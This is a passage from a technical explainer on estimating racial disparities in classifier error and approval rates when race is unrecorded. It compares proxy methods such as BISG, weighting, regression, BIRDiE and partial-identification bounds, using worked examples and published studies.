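This test, like the test of weighting, measured approval rates rather than error rates, and its data contained no surnames. Chen and colleagues argue that the same mechanism accounts for most or all of the overstatement reported with BISG, which also uses location. That seems likely, but surnames should reduce the number of people assigned to the wrong group, and the test can't show by how much.

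### Why gaps shrink within a single place

Chasalow and colleagues seem to contradict the mortgage result. They prove that assignment by highest probability systematically shrinks gaps towards zero. Their proof concerns two groups in one place, with correct membership probabilities, and it assumes that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome once their group and place are known. Under these conditions,

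$$\text{assigned gap}=\text{true gap}\times(1-w_b-w_a)$$

where w_b and w_a are the shares of people wrongly assigned to each group. If both are 20 per cent, a 10-point gap becomes 6 points, just as in the running data when errors depend only on group. Everyone assigned to a group has at least an even chance of belonging to it, so neither share can exceed one half and the gap cannot change sign.

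The results agree because the assumption removes the second source of error. Within one town, whether the auditor assigns a Black resident correctly depends only on the resident's name. If names are unrelated to the outcome, the Black residents assigned correctly and those missed have the same rate, and the only error left is dilution by people wrongly assigned to the group. The mortgage test covered applicants across the whole country, and those the method assigned correctly lived in different places from those it missed. In an appendix, Chasalow and colleagues drop the assumption and derive the two-source formula above.

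An auditor working within a single town can therefore expect assigned groups to understate the gap, unless names are related to the outcome among members of the same group. This could happen if Hispanic residents with Spanish surnames had lower incomes than other Hispanic residents. An auditor comparing groups across many places cannot assume that assigned groups will understate the gap, because they may also overstate it.

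### Regressions that use assigned race

Many audits use a regression, which estimates the difference between groups while holding factors such as age constant. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule under which life insurers would assign each applicant a race using BIFSG (a version of BISG that also uses first names) and include that race in a regression of approvals and premiums. Xin, Hooker and Huang examine this practice in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

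Researchers linked 1,851,858 North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to car insurance premiums from a comparison website. For each voter, they used the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then assigned each voter to the group with the highest BIFSG probability. These assignments matched the reported race of 81 per cent of voters, but 32 per cent of Black voters were assigned to the White group, and 22 per cent of the people assigned to the Black group were White.

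To isolate the effect of this mixing, they gave every voter the average premium for their self-reported group and compared the assigned groups. They then repeated the comparison with the premiums from the website. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group pays than White voters.

| Group | Self-reported race | Assigned race, mixing only | Assigned race, website premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
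| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column follows from the counts of misassigned voters. Because many of the people assigned to the Black group are White, the group averages $2.08 above the true White average instead of $2.66. The people assigned to the White group average $0.37 above the true White average, because 14 per cent of them belong to other groups. The difference between the two assigned groups is therefore $1.71.

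With the website premiums, however, the estimated Black–White gap is 29 per cent larger than the true one. BIFSG tends to assign people to whichever group predominates locally. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code has above the number implied by the statewide share, the method's overcount of Black voters rises by about 22. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its reported intercepts fit only an overcount.) People assigned to the Black group therefore live disproportionately in heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums are higher than race alone would predict. Here this second source of error outweighs the mixing.

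The problem remained after controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. The Black–White gap was then $1.74 using self-reported race and $2.27 using assigned race. For the other groups, the two estimates differed by less than six cents.

These premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so location probably affects them more than it affects voters' actual bills, which also reflect credit and driving records. The overstatement may therefore differ in size at a real insurer. The study still undermines a common defence of assigning each person a single race, that misclassification only adds noise and so makes an audit conservative.

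### Advertising audits that miss real skew

Some auditors must assign each person to one group. An outsider testing whether a platform shows job advertisements equally to Black and White users gets only totals for the people who saw them, so the outsider can't weight each recipient by probability. Instead, the auditor builds an audience with half its members assigned to each group, then runs two advertisements to it at the same time, one for something the platform might steer towards one group and one that is neutral. The skew is the difference between the two advertisements in the Black share of recipients.

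Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) study how misassignment affects this test in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. They applied BISG with a cut-off of 0.5 to 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of those assigned to the Black group, 47 per cent were White and 3 per cent belonged to other groups. An audience meant to be half Black would be about a third Black.

They prove that, under their assumptions, assigned race always understates the skew. With the North Carolina error rates, their formulas give a measured skew of 3.3 points when the true skew is 10. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, about 650 of whom saw each advertisement, the auditor missed true skews of roughly 4 to 13 points that would have been statistically significant with self-reported race. Larger audiences narrowed this range.

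Imana and colleagues also propose a correction, which uses known error rates to estimate how many recipients really belong to each group. It detected the skews that the ordinary test missed. The trial was favourable because the simulated audiences had exactly the error rates the correction assumed. A real audience's error rates would differ from these by chance, and the method does not yet allow for that.

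Raising the cut-off to 0.7 also helped. The White share of people assigned to the Black group fell from 47 to 38 per cent, and the auditor missed fewer real skews. In the mortgage test, however, a higher cut-off made the estimates worse.

The difference comes from Imana and colleagues' assumption that the platform responds only to a user's true race, so that Black users in mixed neighbourhoods get the same treatment as those in mostly Black ones. They defend this assumption by noting that Meta bases delivery on detailed behavioural data, which probably track true race better than BISG does. But such data may also reflect where people live. If a platform showed fewer job advertisements to everyone in mostly Black neighbourhoods, assigning each person to one group could exaggerate the skew, and a higher cut-off could exaggerate it further.

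## Estimating group rates by regression on membership probabilities

The weighted estimator is right when the classifier flags honest blue and green customers in the same neighbourhood equally often. Suppose the auditor instead assumes that the classifier flags honest blue customers at one rate and honest green customers at another, wherever they live and whatever their surname. The counts from the two neighbourhoods are then enough to work out both rates.

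### Separating the two rates

Take the honest customers with particular proxy variables Z, such as everyone who lives in Northside. The share of them whom the classifier flags is always an average of the local blue and green rates, weighted by the two groups' shares. If Z makes no difference within a group, the two rates are the same everywhere. Call them r_b and r_a. With p as the probability that an honest customer with that Z is blue,

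$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Z,\,Y=0)=p\,r_b+(1-p)\,r_a$$

For the running data this gives two equations:

$$0.8\,r_b+0.2\,r_a=0.18,\qquad 0.2\,r_b+0.8\,r_a=0.12$$

The solution is 20 per cent for blue and 10 per cent for green. The gap is 10 points, while weighting gives 3.6.

With thousands of surnames and places, no single pair of rates fits every equation, because of chance variation. The auditor can instead use least-squares regression to predict Ŷ from p among honest customers. The height of the fitted line at p = 1 is the blue rate, its height at p = 0 is the green rate, and its slope is the gap. With more than two groups, the auditor uses every group's probability as a predictor and leaves out the intercept, so each coefficient is one group's rate.

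Elzayn and colleagues define this regression for error rates. Its slope, the regression gap, is Cov(p, Ŷ)/Var(p), while the weighted gap is Cov(p, Ŷ)/[p̄(1 − p̄)]. In the running example, the covariance is 0.009, so the regression gap is 0.009/0.09 = 0.1 and the weighted gap is 0.009/0.25 = 0.036. Because Var(p) cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), the regression gap has the same sign as the weighted gap and is at least as large in magnitude. Their ratio, 2.8 here, depends only on the membership probabilities, not on the classifier.

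Least squares can produce estimates below 0 or above 100 per cent. If the classifier flagged 300 of the 1,000 honest customers in Northside and 50 of the 1,000 in Southside, the estimates would be 38 per cent for blue and −3 per cent for green. Maximum likelihood avoids this by considering only rates between 0 and 100 per cent and choosing those that make the observed flags most probable. Here it gives about 35 per cent for blue and 0 for green. In the running example, the two methods agree.

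### When errors depend on place

If the classifier's errors depend only on neighbourhood, the true gap in the running data is 3.6 points. The regression still gives 10. Elzayn and colleagues show that the bias is

$$\text{regression gap}-\text{true gap}=\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,\,p\mid A,\,Y=0)\,\big|\,Y=0\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(p\mid Y=0)}$$

The numerator is positive if, within each group, the classifier more often flags people with a high probability of being blue. That happens here because, among both blue and green customers, those in Northside have a higher p and a higher false positive rate than those in Southside. The bias is 0.00576/0.09, or 6.4 percentage points.

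The original 300 customers show the method at its best and its worst. Gaps are blue minus green, in percentage points.

| Measure | With labels | Weighted | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 14.0 | 10.8 | 30.0 |
| False negative rate | −10.0 | −3.6 | −10.0 |
| Overall error rate | 6.0 | 6.0 | 16.7 |

The classifier misses 20 per cent of fraud by blue customers and 30 per cent of fraud by green customers in both neighbourhoods, so the regression estimates that gap exactly. But the classifier flags honest customers of either group 15 percentage points more often in Northside than in Southside. The regression attributes this difference to group membership, so its estimate of the gap between the groups' false positive rates is more than double the true gap. With these membership probabilities, regression is more accurate than weighting only if the effect of neighbourhood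 on a customer's error rate is less than 0.6 times the effect of group.

Regression also magnifies chance variation. In the running data, its 95 per cent margin of error is about 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 for weighting. If the neighbourhoods were 60 and 40 per cent blue instead of 80 and 20, regression on the same counts would give a gap of 30 points, with a margin of error of about 16.

Fisher and colleagues recommend checking for this with the condition number, which measures how far small changes in the outcomes can move the estimated rates. It is 1.7 for the running data and 5 for the 60–40 version. If everyone had the same probability, it would be infinite, and no regression could separate the groups.

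### BIRDiE and the comparison of surnames within a place

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, propose BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), a method that allows outcomes to depend on place. It requires only that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same group who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics in the model. For example, it assumes that White neighbours named Smith and Thomas are equally likely to register as Democrats. Black and White neighbours named Smith may differ, which the weighted estimator does not allow.

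Suppose the card issuer has 3,000 customers, in the same proportions as the original 300, and also uses their surnames. Half the honest customers have surnames whose holders are 80 per cent blue, and the other half have surnames whose holders are 20 per cent blue.

| Neighbourhood | Surname | Honest | Flagged | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | mostly blue | 680 | 202 | 0.94 |
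| Northside | mostly green | 320 | 88 | 0.50 |
| Southside | mostly blue | 320 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Southside | mostly green | 680 | 70 | 0.06 |

The auditor solves a separate pair of equations for each neighbourhood. This gives rates of 30 per cent for blue and 25 per cent for green in Northside, and 15 and 10 per cent in Southside. Since 80 per cent of honest blue customers live in Northside, their overall rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15, or 27 per cent. The green rate is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10, or 13 per cent. Both overall rates are correct, but the estimates depend on small differences in rates between surnames, such as 29.7 against 27.5 per cent in Northside. The margin of error for the gap between them is therefore about 6 points, even with 2,000 honest customers.

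BIRDiE replaces these separate regressions with a Bayesian model that keeps every rate between 0 and 1. Some versions also stabilise the estimates for places with few people by drawing on data from other places. The usual fitting procedure alternates between estimating the rates and using them to update each person's membership probability.

If blue and green customers in the running example have false positive rates of 20 and 10 per cent, a flag raises an honest Northside customer's probability of being blue from 0.8 to 0.16/0.18, or 0.89, and an honest Southside customer's from 0.2 to 0.33. Weighting the 180 Northside and 120 Southside false positives by these updated probabilities gives 160 + 40 = 200 blue false positives among 1,000 honest blue customers, or 20 per cent. McCartan and colleagues prove that weighting by the updated probabilities always reproduces the BIRDiE estimate.

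Surnames can be related to outcomes within a group for several reasons. People may discriminate by name. Broad groups also contain communities with different surnames and circumstances, such as Asian Americans of Indian and Vietnamese origin. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) gives marriage as another reason. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, her surname reflects his race instead of hers, and her outcomes may differ from those of other women in her group. According to the paper, the resulting bias is likely to persist under BIRDiE.

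### Tests on voters and an application to taxes

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose registrations record both race and party. They estimated how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than White voters do.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighting | 16.8 points |
| Assignment by highest probability | 26.5 points |
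| BIRDiE (two versions) | 48.8 and 48.9 points |

BIRDiE reduced the error of the weighted estimate by about 85 per cent (the paper's abstract says "up to 84%").

To look for violations of the surname assumption, they sorted surnames into nine groups by origin. Party registration still correlated with these groups after controlling for race and place, but most of the correlations were around 0.01. Adding the surname groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1.0 point on average and 3.6 points at most.

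*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tests the assumption directly by checking whether surnames predict party among voters who report the same race and live in the same county. Among White voters, estimated Democratic registration was 4.3 points lower for surnames implying a 100% probability of being Black than for those implying 0%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Among Black voters, it was 1.0 point lower, with a margin of about 7. These results are consistent with the assumption, but the samples, each with fewer than 5,000 voters, are too small to rule out moderate violations.

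Party registration is a favourable test because it differs so much between Black and White neighbours. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) also tests outcomes that depend heavily on where people live. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated gaps between minority and White voters.

| Outcome | BISG without BIRDiE | BISG with BIRDiE |
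|---|---|---|
| Registered as a Democrat | 22.7 | 5.4 |
| Voted regularly | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Lives in a higher-income area | 7.2 | 7.0 |

BIRDiE hardly helped with the last outcome, perhaps partly because it assumes that surname and outcome are unrelated within a group. Dasanaike also found that Hispanic voters with White-sounding names live disproportionately in wealthier neighbourhoods, which violates that assumption.

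McCartan and colleagues also applied BIRDiE to 17.1 million US tax returns for 2019, a tenth of the total, to find out who claims the mortgage interest deduction. They estimate that 10.6 per cent of White filers claimed it, compared with 6.5 per cent of Black, 4.6 per cent of Hispanic and about 12 per cent of Asian filers. Lower rates of mortgage holding could account for the Black–White gap, but Hispanic filers claimed the deduction 2.5 percentage points less often than expected from their rate of mortgage holding.

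The tax authority does not record race, so nobody can check these figures against recorded race, as was possible in the voter test. If Hispanic filers with White-sounding names are wealthier and claim the deduction more often, the estimated Hispanic–White gap is probably somewhat too large.

### Regression in a partly simulated mortgage test

Sam Fisher and colleagues use plain least squares and maximum likelihood, without separate rates for each place. (Robin Fisher, a co-author of the BIRDiE paper, is a different person.) With ordinary BISG probabilities, their methods therefore require both surname and place to be unrelated to approval within each racial group. In their simulations, regression became less accurate than weighting once living in one of five areas changed an applicant's chance of approval by about 30 percentage points.

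A proposed fallback is to use probabilities based on surname alone. In the issuer's data, the classifier flags 242 of the 1,000 honest customers with mostly blue surnames and 158 of the 1,000 with mostly green ones. Solving the two equations with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the correct rates, 27 per cent for the blue group and 13 per cent for the green group, even though the calculation ignores neighbourhood. This works because surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group in these data, as BISG assumes.

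Their second proposal uses income to adjust the overall group shares that go into BISG, since mortgage applicants are richer than the general population. In Los Angeles, this lowered the assumed Hispanic share from 45 to 26 per cent, but the true share of applicants was 17 per cent. The assumed White share rose from 28 to 42 per cent, almost exactly the true share. The assumed Asian and Pacific Islander share stayed at 16 per cent, half the true share.

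The test used 54,248 real mortgage applications from 2023, with each applicant's actual race, census tract and approval decision. The public data have no surnames, so Fisher and colleagues drew them at random according to race, and repeated this 10,000 times. The true Black approval rate was 86.9 per cent of the White rate. The typical error in this ratio was 10.6 percentage points for weighting with standard BISG and 2.2 for least squares with the income adjustment.

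This comparison changes both the estimator and the group shares, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to regression. The random surnames also guarantee that surname is unrelated to approval within each racial group, which is the assumption that most needs testing. The income-adjusted shares gave better results than the applicants' true racial shares, which suggests that some errors happened to cancel. Surname-only probabilities did worse than BISG, with condition numbers about three times as high, but the test put them at a disadvantage because only surnames varied between runs and addresses stayed fixed.

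The authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. All three work for Stratyfy, which sells financial institutions machine-learning software for credit, fraud and compliance decisions, according to Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models*.

### From approval rates to error rates

None of these tests measured a classifier's error rates. To estimate a false positive rate, the auditor must run the regression only on people whose true label is negative, using membership probabilities that are calibrated among those people. To estimate a false negative rate, the auditor must do the same with people whose true label is positive.

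McCartan and colleagues describe an alternative for outcomes that depend on a second variable, and it also works for error rates. The auditor runs two regressions using everyone in the data, one for the share of people who are false positives and one for the share who are truly negative. For each group, dividing the first estimate by the second gives the false positive rate. With this method, the probabilities need to be calibrated only across customers as a whole.

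Suppose Northside and Southside each have 1,000 customers, and 80 per cent of customers in Northside and 20 per cent in Southside are blue. Half of blue customers and a fifth of green customers are fraudulent, and the false positive rate is 20 per cent for blue customers and 10 per cent for green customers.

| Neighbourhood | Customers | Honest | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 1,000 | 560 | 96 |
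| Southside | 1,000 | 740 | 84 |

The regressions estimate that 10 per cent of blue customers and 8 per cent of green customers are false positives, and that 50 and 80 per cent are honest. Dividing the first share by the second gives the correct false positive rates, 10/50 = 20 per cent for blue and 8/80 = 10 per cent for green. Running the regression only on honest customers, still with membership probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, would give 19.1 and 9.4 per cent.

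This approach also requires the true outcomes to be unrelated to the proxy variables within each group. For the card issuer, surname and neighbourhood must not predict fraud among customers of the same group. BIRDiE relaxes this assumption by requiring only that surname be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same group in the same place.

### Classifiers that use place or its correlates

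Many classifiers use a person's address, or facts that vary with it, such as income. This is a serious problem for plain regression, which turned a 14-point gap into a 30-point gap in the issuer's data. BIRDiE can handle such a classifier if the geographic units used to fit it are small enough. If a credit model uses postcodes but the auditor fits BIRDiE by county, differences between postcodes can still distort the estimate when surnames within a group also vary by postcode.

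McCartan and colleagues regard weighting as appropriate when the membership probabilities include all the information an algorithm uses, but that condition is hard to meet and isn't enough for error rates. The debts and payment history in a typical credit model probably differ between racial groups even among neighbours with the same surname. If so, weighting is biased, while BIRDiE is biased only to the extent that those inputs vary with surname among neighbours of the same group. For most such models, BIRDiE's assumption that they don't vary in this way is more believable than the assumption behind weighting. It is much less believable for a model that uses names directly, or for one that penalises short credit histories if recent immigrants have both shorter histories and distinctive surnames.

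Within one place, weighting and least-squares regression give the same answer only if the probabilities separate the groups perfectly or the weighted estimate shows no gap. An auditor therefore has to choose between them or, under certain conditions, report both as the ends of a range. A labelled subset can help the auditor choose. Among honest customers who have reported being blue, the auditor can check whether the classifier flags those with a high probability of being blue more often than the rest. If it does, plain regression is likely to exaggerate the gap. Repeating the check within each neighbourhood shows whether BIRDiE has the same problem.

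## Reporting a range instead of a single gap

For the issuer's 2,000 honest customers, weighting gives a gap of 3.6 points between the blue and green false positive rates, and regression gives 10. An auditor who can't defend the assumptions behind either estimate can still report the range of gaps compatible with the counts.

### What the counts allow on their own

Northside and Southside each have 1,000 honest customers. In Northside, 800 of the 1,000 are blue, and the classifier flags 180 of the 1,000. In Southside, 200 of the 1,000 are blue, and the classifier flags 120 of the 1,000. In both places, the blue customers and the other customers are each numerous enough to account for all the false positives.

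| Allocation | Blue false positives (Northside, Southside) | Green false positives (Northside, Southside) | Blue rate | Green rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blue | 180, 120 | 0, 0 | 30% | 0% | +30 points |
| All green | 0, 0 | 180, 120 | 0% | 30% | −30 points |

Moving one false positive from blue to green lowers the gap by 0.2 points, so the gaps in between are possible too.

Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range. Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink as the sample grows. With 2,000 customers, sampling error adds about 3 points at each end. With 200,000 customers in the same proportions, it would add only 0.3 points, but the range itself would still run from −30 to +30.

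*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) derives the exact range for selection rates, error rates and predictive values. Suppose a place has n honest customers, of whom b are blue and f are flagged. The number of blue false positives is between max(0, f + b − n) and min(f, b). The lower limit exceeds zero when more of these customers are flagged than are green, because the excess must be blue.

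This happens with the original 300 customers. In Northside, the classifier flags 29 honest customers, but only 20 of the honest customers there are green, so at least 9 of the 29, and possibly all, are blue. In Southside, any number of the 11 false positives could be blue. The false positive rate is therefore between 9 and 40 per cent for blue customers and between 0 and 31 per cent for green customers. The gap is between −22 and +40 points, a range that includes the true gap of 14.

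Kallus and colleagues prove that their ranges are sharp, meaning that each range contains all the gaps consistent with the data and no others, so narrowing it requires more data or assumptions. They conclude that any single estimate is "fundamentally spurious". That seems a little too strong, since the estimate of 3.6 points is correct if neighbours fare alike, but it is fair criticism of an audit that reports 3.6 without stating that assumption.

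Better proxy variables narrow the range. If Northside were 95 per cent blue and Southside 5 per cent, the same false positive counts would allow gaps from −4 to +16 points. Northside would have to be more than 97 per cent blue and Southside more than 97 per cent green before we could tell from the counts alone which group fares worse. Rare errors also narrow the range. If the classifier flagged only 1 per cent of honest customers in each neighbourhood, the gap could not exceed 2 points in either direction, although the ratio of the two rates could be anything.

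All these figures still assume that the membership probabilities are right among honest customers. The paper's error-rate formula assumes only that they are right among customers in general, so it gives a wider range, from −40 to +49 points for the original 300 customers. At the upper end, all 40 false positives are blue, and all 30 of Northside's green customers are honest and unflagged. That leaves only 81 honest blue customers across the two neighbourhoods, so the blue rate is 40/81, or 49 per cent, and the green rate is zero.

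### Two tests of the widest range

Kallus and colleagues tried their method on 14,903 US mortgage applications from White, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They compared approval rates, using county, income or both as proxy variables. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero, and adding income to county barely narrowed them.

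They also tried assuming that the racial make-up of approved applicants changes only gradually with income. This narrowed the range based on income alone enough to suggest that lenders approved White applicants more often than Black applicants, or about equally often. However, they used the strictest limit on the rate of change that the data did not contradict, so this assumption could not narrow the range any further.

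The other test concerned an error rate and gave clearer results. An algorithm recommended a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. Doctors had already established the best dose for each patient. The true positive rate was the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended one. With two genes as proxy variables, the range showed that this rate was lower for Asian patients than for the others. Adding patients' current medications as proxies showed that the rate was higher for Black patients than for the others. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear.

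The genes worked well because they predict both race and the right dose. Few auditors have comparable proxies. A card issuer with names and addresses will probably get a result closer to the mortgage one.

An auditor comparing three or more groups needs more than a separate range for each pair, because the extremes of those ranges may not be possible at the same time. A false positive assigned to the Black group to reach one extreme can't also be assigned to the Asian group to reach another. Kallus and colleagues use linear programming, a standard way of finding the largest value of a quantity under constraints, to map which gaps can occur together.

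### Bounds from separate, overlapping data sets

Membership probabilities are one way to connect a company's records to a census. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the two data sets instead. In its example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a public table gives ethnicity by occupation. The auditor lists the possible joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, applies the bank's model to each and records the gap in approval rates.

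Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations of values, and the two sources leave only two numbers free. Ramineni and colleagues try 100 values of each, which gives up to 10,000 candidate distributions. If the bank's mix of occupations differs from the census mix, they keep the census mix and take from the bank only the share of savers within each occupation.

In 25,000 simulated audits, the range always contained the true gap, but it was 57 points wide on average. The mean of all the feasible gaps was within 0.2 points of the truth when averaged across the simulations, and Ramineni and colleagues present it as a reasonably accurate estimate. I doubt that it is, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled in that average. The errors in individual audits had a standard deviation of 15 points, and an auditor who carries out only one audit doesn't benefit from the cancelling.

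Even a wide range can show whether a disparity crosses a threshold. US employment regulators treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as possible evidence of discrimination. When Ramineni and colleagues applied the method to Adult, a standard data set on income, every feasible ratio between the selection rates of the two sexes was below 80 per cent.

They also tested a single estimate, which assumes that savings are unrelated to ethnicity within an occupation. This is the weighted estimator with occupation as the proxy variable. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the estimate differed from the true ratio between racial groups by less than 0.001, but on Adult it differed from the true ratio between the sexes by 0.047. The method for finding ranges has so far covered only selection rates and three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of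 variables.

### Narrowing the range with a labelled subset

Suppose some of the issuer's customers have reported their group. The auditor can then make two comparisons among the honest ones:

- **Between neighbours:** among people with the same membership probability, does the classifier flag blue customers more often than green ones? If so, the weighted gap is too low.
- **Within groups:** among people of the same group, does the classifier flag those with a high probability of being blue more often than the rest? If so, the regression gap is too high.

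Each comparison gives the sign of a covariance in the bias formulas from the earlier sections. Elzayn and colleagues use these signs to turn the two estimates into bounds. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate, here 3.6 and 10 points.

In the earlier case with a true gap of 6.8 points, the classifier flags blue customers 5 points more often than their green neighbours, and Northside customers 3 points more often than Southside customers of the same group. Both covariances are positive, and the true gap is halfway between the two estimates.

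The comparisons are informative even when the answers differ. The table combines them with the limits of ±30 points.

| Flags blue customers more often than green neighbours | Flags Northside more often within each group | Range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.6 to 10 points |
| Yes | No | 10 to 30 points |
| No | Yes | −30 to 3.6 points |

Two negative answers can't occur with these counts. They would require a negative weighted gap.

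If an auditor can establish that blue customers fare worse than their green neighbours, but the comparison within groups is unclear, the gap is between 3.6 and 30 points. This range is wide, but it is enough to show that the blue group fares worse overall.

### The test on voter turnout

Elzayn and colleagues tested these bounds on their voter-turnout models for six Southern states. For each state, they took 150,000 voters and used the reported race of only 1,500 of them. They compared their ranges for the gaps in selection rates, false positive rates and true positive rates with those of Kallus and colleagues.

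Allowing for sampling error, both methods' ranges contained the true gap every time. The ranges from the labelled subset were on average 3.8 times, and at most 5.5 times, narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues. They almost always showed which group had the higher rate, while the ranges of Kallus and colleagues consistently extended from −50 to +50 points.

Much of this advantage comes from using the 1,500 labels to learn about errors within each group. The method of Kallus and colleagues cannot use the labels this way, although Elzayn and colleagues did use them to estimate its inputs. The advantage was smaller on the COMPAS data, where the test set had only 1,226 people, half of them labelled.

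The membership probabilities were imperfectly calibrated and tended to overstate the chance that a voter was Black, but the bounds still held. Worse calibration could make the bounds fail, because the theorem assumes that the probabilities are calibrated among the people in the denominator.

### How many labels the comparisons need

In the voter test, the ranges contained the true values, but the paper gives no error rate for the signs. We can estimate one from the invented data, using the case with a true gap of 6.8 points and assuming that the issuer has a very large number of customers and picks honest ones at random to label.

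| Labelled honest customers | Chance that both signs come out right | Margin of error for the gap, using only the labelled customers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 50% | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | about 82% | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | about 99% | 2.0 points |

With 200 labels, the auditor can judge whether to trust the range little better than by chance. With 5,000, the signs are reliable, but the auditor hardly needs them, because the ordinary per-group comparison on the labelled customers gives an interval about 4 points wide, narrower than the 6.4-point range from 3.6 to 10.

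The method is most useful between these extremes, or when the auditor has other evidence for the signs, such as a labelled study of a similar classifier. Even with 1,000 labels, a good alternative is to use them to estimate the size of the weighted estimator's bias as well as its sign. The gap corrected for this bias would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

Only some of the 1,500 labels in the voter test were relevant to the false positive rate for turnout, which counts only people who did not vote. In Florida, 57 per cent of registered voters turned out and 14 per cent were Black, so the labels probably included about 90 Black non-voters. A direct comparison using only the labels would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Elzayn and colleagues don't report that comparison.

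Their ranges were probably narrower than that. In a version of the test with a different type of model, they report bounds within 5 points of the true gap. But bounds that close mean the covariances were small. Small covariances are the hardest to tell from zero, so their signs may have been less certain than they appear in the results.

In a related experiment, Elzayn and colleagues trained new models, requiring both covariances to have the same sign. This requirement held in the labelled subset in only 81 per cent of runs, but the range between the two estimates, including their margins of error, contained the true gap in 97 per cent.

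All of this assumes that the customers who report their group are a random subset. Suppose instead that honest blue customers who were flagged are half as likely as other honest customers to report their group. In the case with a true gap of 6.8 points, the blue false positive rate among Northside respondents falls from 19 to 10.5 per cent, while the green rate stays at 14. In Southside the blue rate falls from 16 to 8.7 per cent, while the green rate stays at 11. The blue rate now appears lower than the green rate in both areas, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the gap is below 3.6 points.

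### Choosing plausible errors when there are no labels

Without labels, an auditor can ask how wrong the membership probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Wastvedt and colleagues base theirs on the two average membership errors in their bias formula, which for a false positive rate are ε among the false positives and ε′ among the true negatives. The method has four steps:

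1. Choose a plausible range for each error.
2. Calculate the bias of the weighted rate for the most extreme combinations.
3. Subtract the bias from the weighted rate, which gives a range of corrected rates.
4. Repeat this in each bootstrap resample, calculate a confidence interval for each combination, and report everything from the lowest limit to the highest.

In the third step, the paper's text adds the bias. This must be a slip, because the paper defines bias as the estimate minus the truth, so the bias should be subtracted. In the earlier check of the formula, subtracting the bias of −3.2 points from the weighted blue rate gives the correct 20 per cent, while adding it gives 13.6 per cent.

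The calculation also requires the group's true share of the people in the denominator, which Wastvedt and colleagues suggest taking from published figures. If the issuer knows that half its honest customers are blue, choosing ε also determines ε′. The probabilities already average one half, so if they are too low among the 300 false positives, they must be too high among the 1,700 true negatives by the same total amount.

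The false positives in the running data have an average 56 per cent probability of being blue. Suppose the auditor thinks the true share could be up to 10 points higher or lower. Then between 138 and 198 of the 300 false positives are blue, the blue rate is between 13.8 and 19.8 per cent, and the gap is between −2.4 and 9.6 points. Including sampling error widens the range for the gap to about −4 to 12 points. Letting ε′ also vary by 10 points, independently of ε, would widen the range for the blue rate to 11.4 to 22.2 per cent, but most of the extra width would come from combinations of ε and ε′ that can't occur.

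It may be more useful to report the point at which the conclusion changes. The gap disappears if 50 per cent of the false positives are blue instead of 56 per cent, and readers can judge whether an error of 6 points is likely. If the auditor puts no limit on the error, the blue share of false positives can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the range is again −30 to +30 points.

The hard part is choosing which errors to allow for. In simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, a range of ±3 points was enough even when group membership strongly affected the outcome, but the membership probabilities were almost perfectly accurate. In the case with a true gap of 6.8 points, ε is about −5 points, so a range of ±3 points would give a gap between 1.8 and 5.4 points, which excludes the true gap. Checking whether the probabilities are right on average wouldn't reveal the problem, because in this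 case they are exactly right on average.

Wastvedt and colleagues also give a formula that bounds the bias without requiring a choice of errors. The bound is valid if ε and ε′ have the same sign, and it depends mainly on how far the average probability is from the group's true share. This makes it unsafe for the kind of bias that matters most in the running data. When the true rates are 20 and 10 per cent, the average probability equals the group's true share and the bound is zero, but the actual bias is 3.2 points. In the earlier example with unequal base rates, the bound is valid but is about 21 points, far above the actual bias of about 0.2.

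### The osteoporosis audit

Wastvedt and colleagues applied sensitivity analysis to their version of SCORE, a tool for deciding from a woman's medical history whether she needs a bone scan. They trained a model on the records of women in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, to predict who would be diagnosed with osteoporosis within six months of a fracture, and tested it on 100,000 records. They left out Asian American or Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because they had no reliable osteoporosis rates for these groups.

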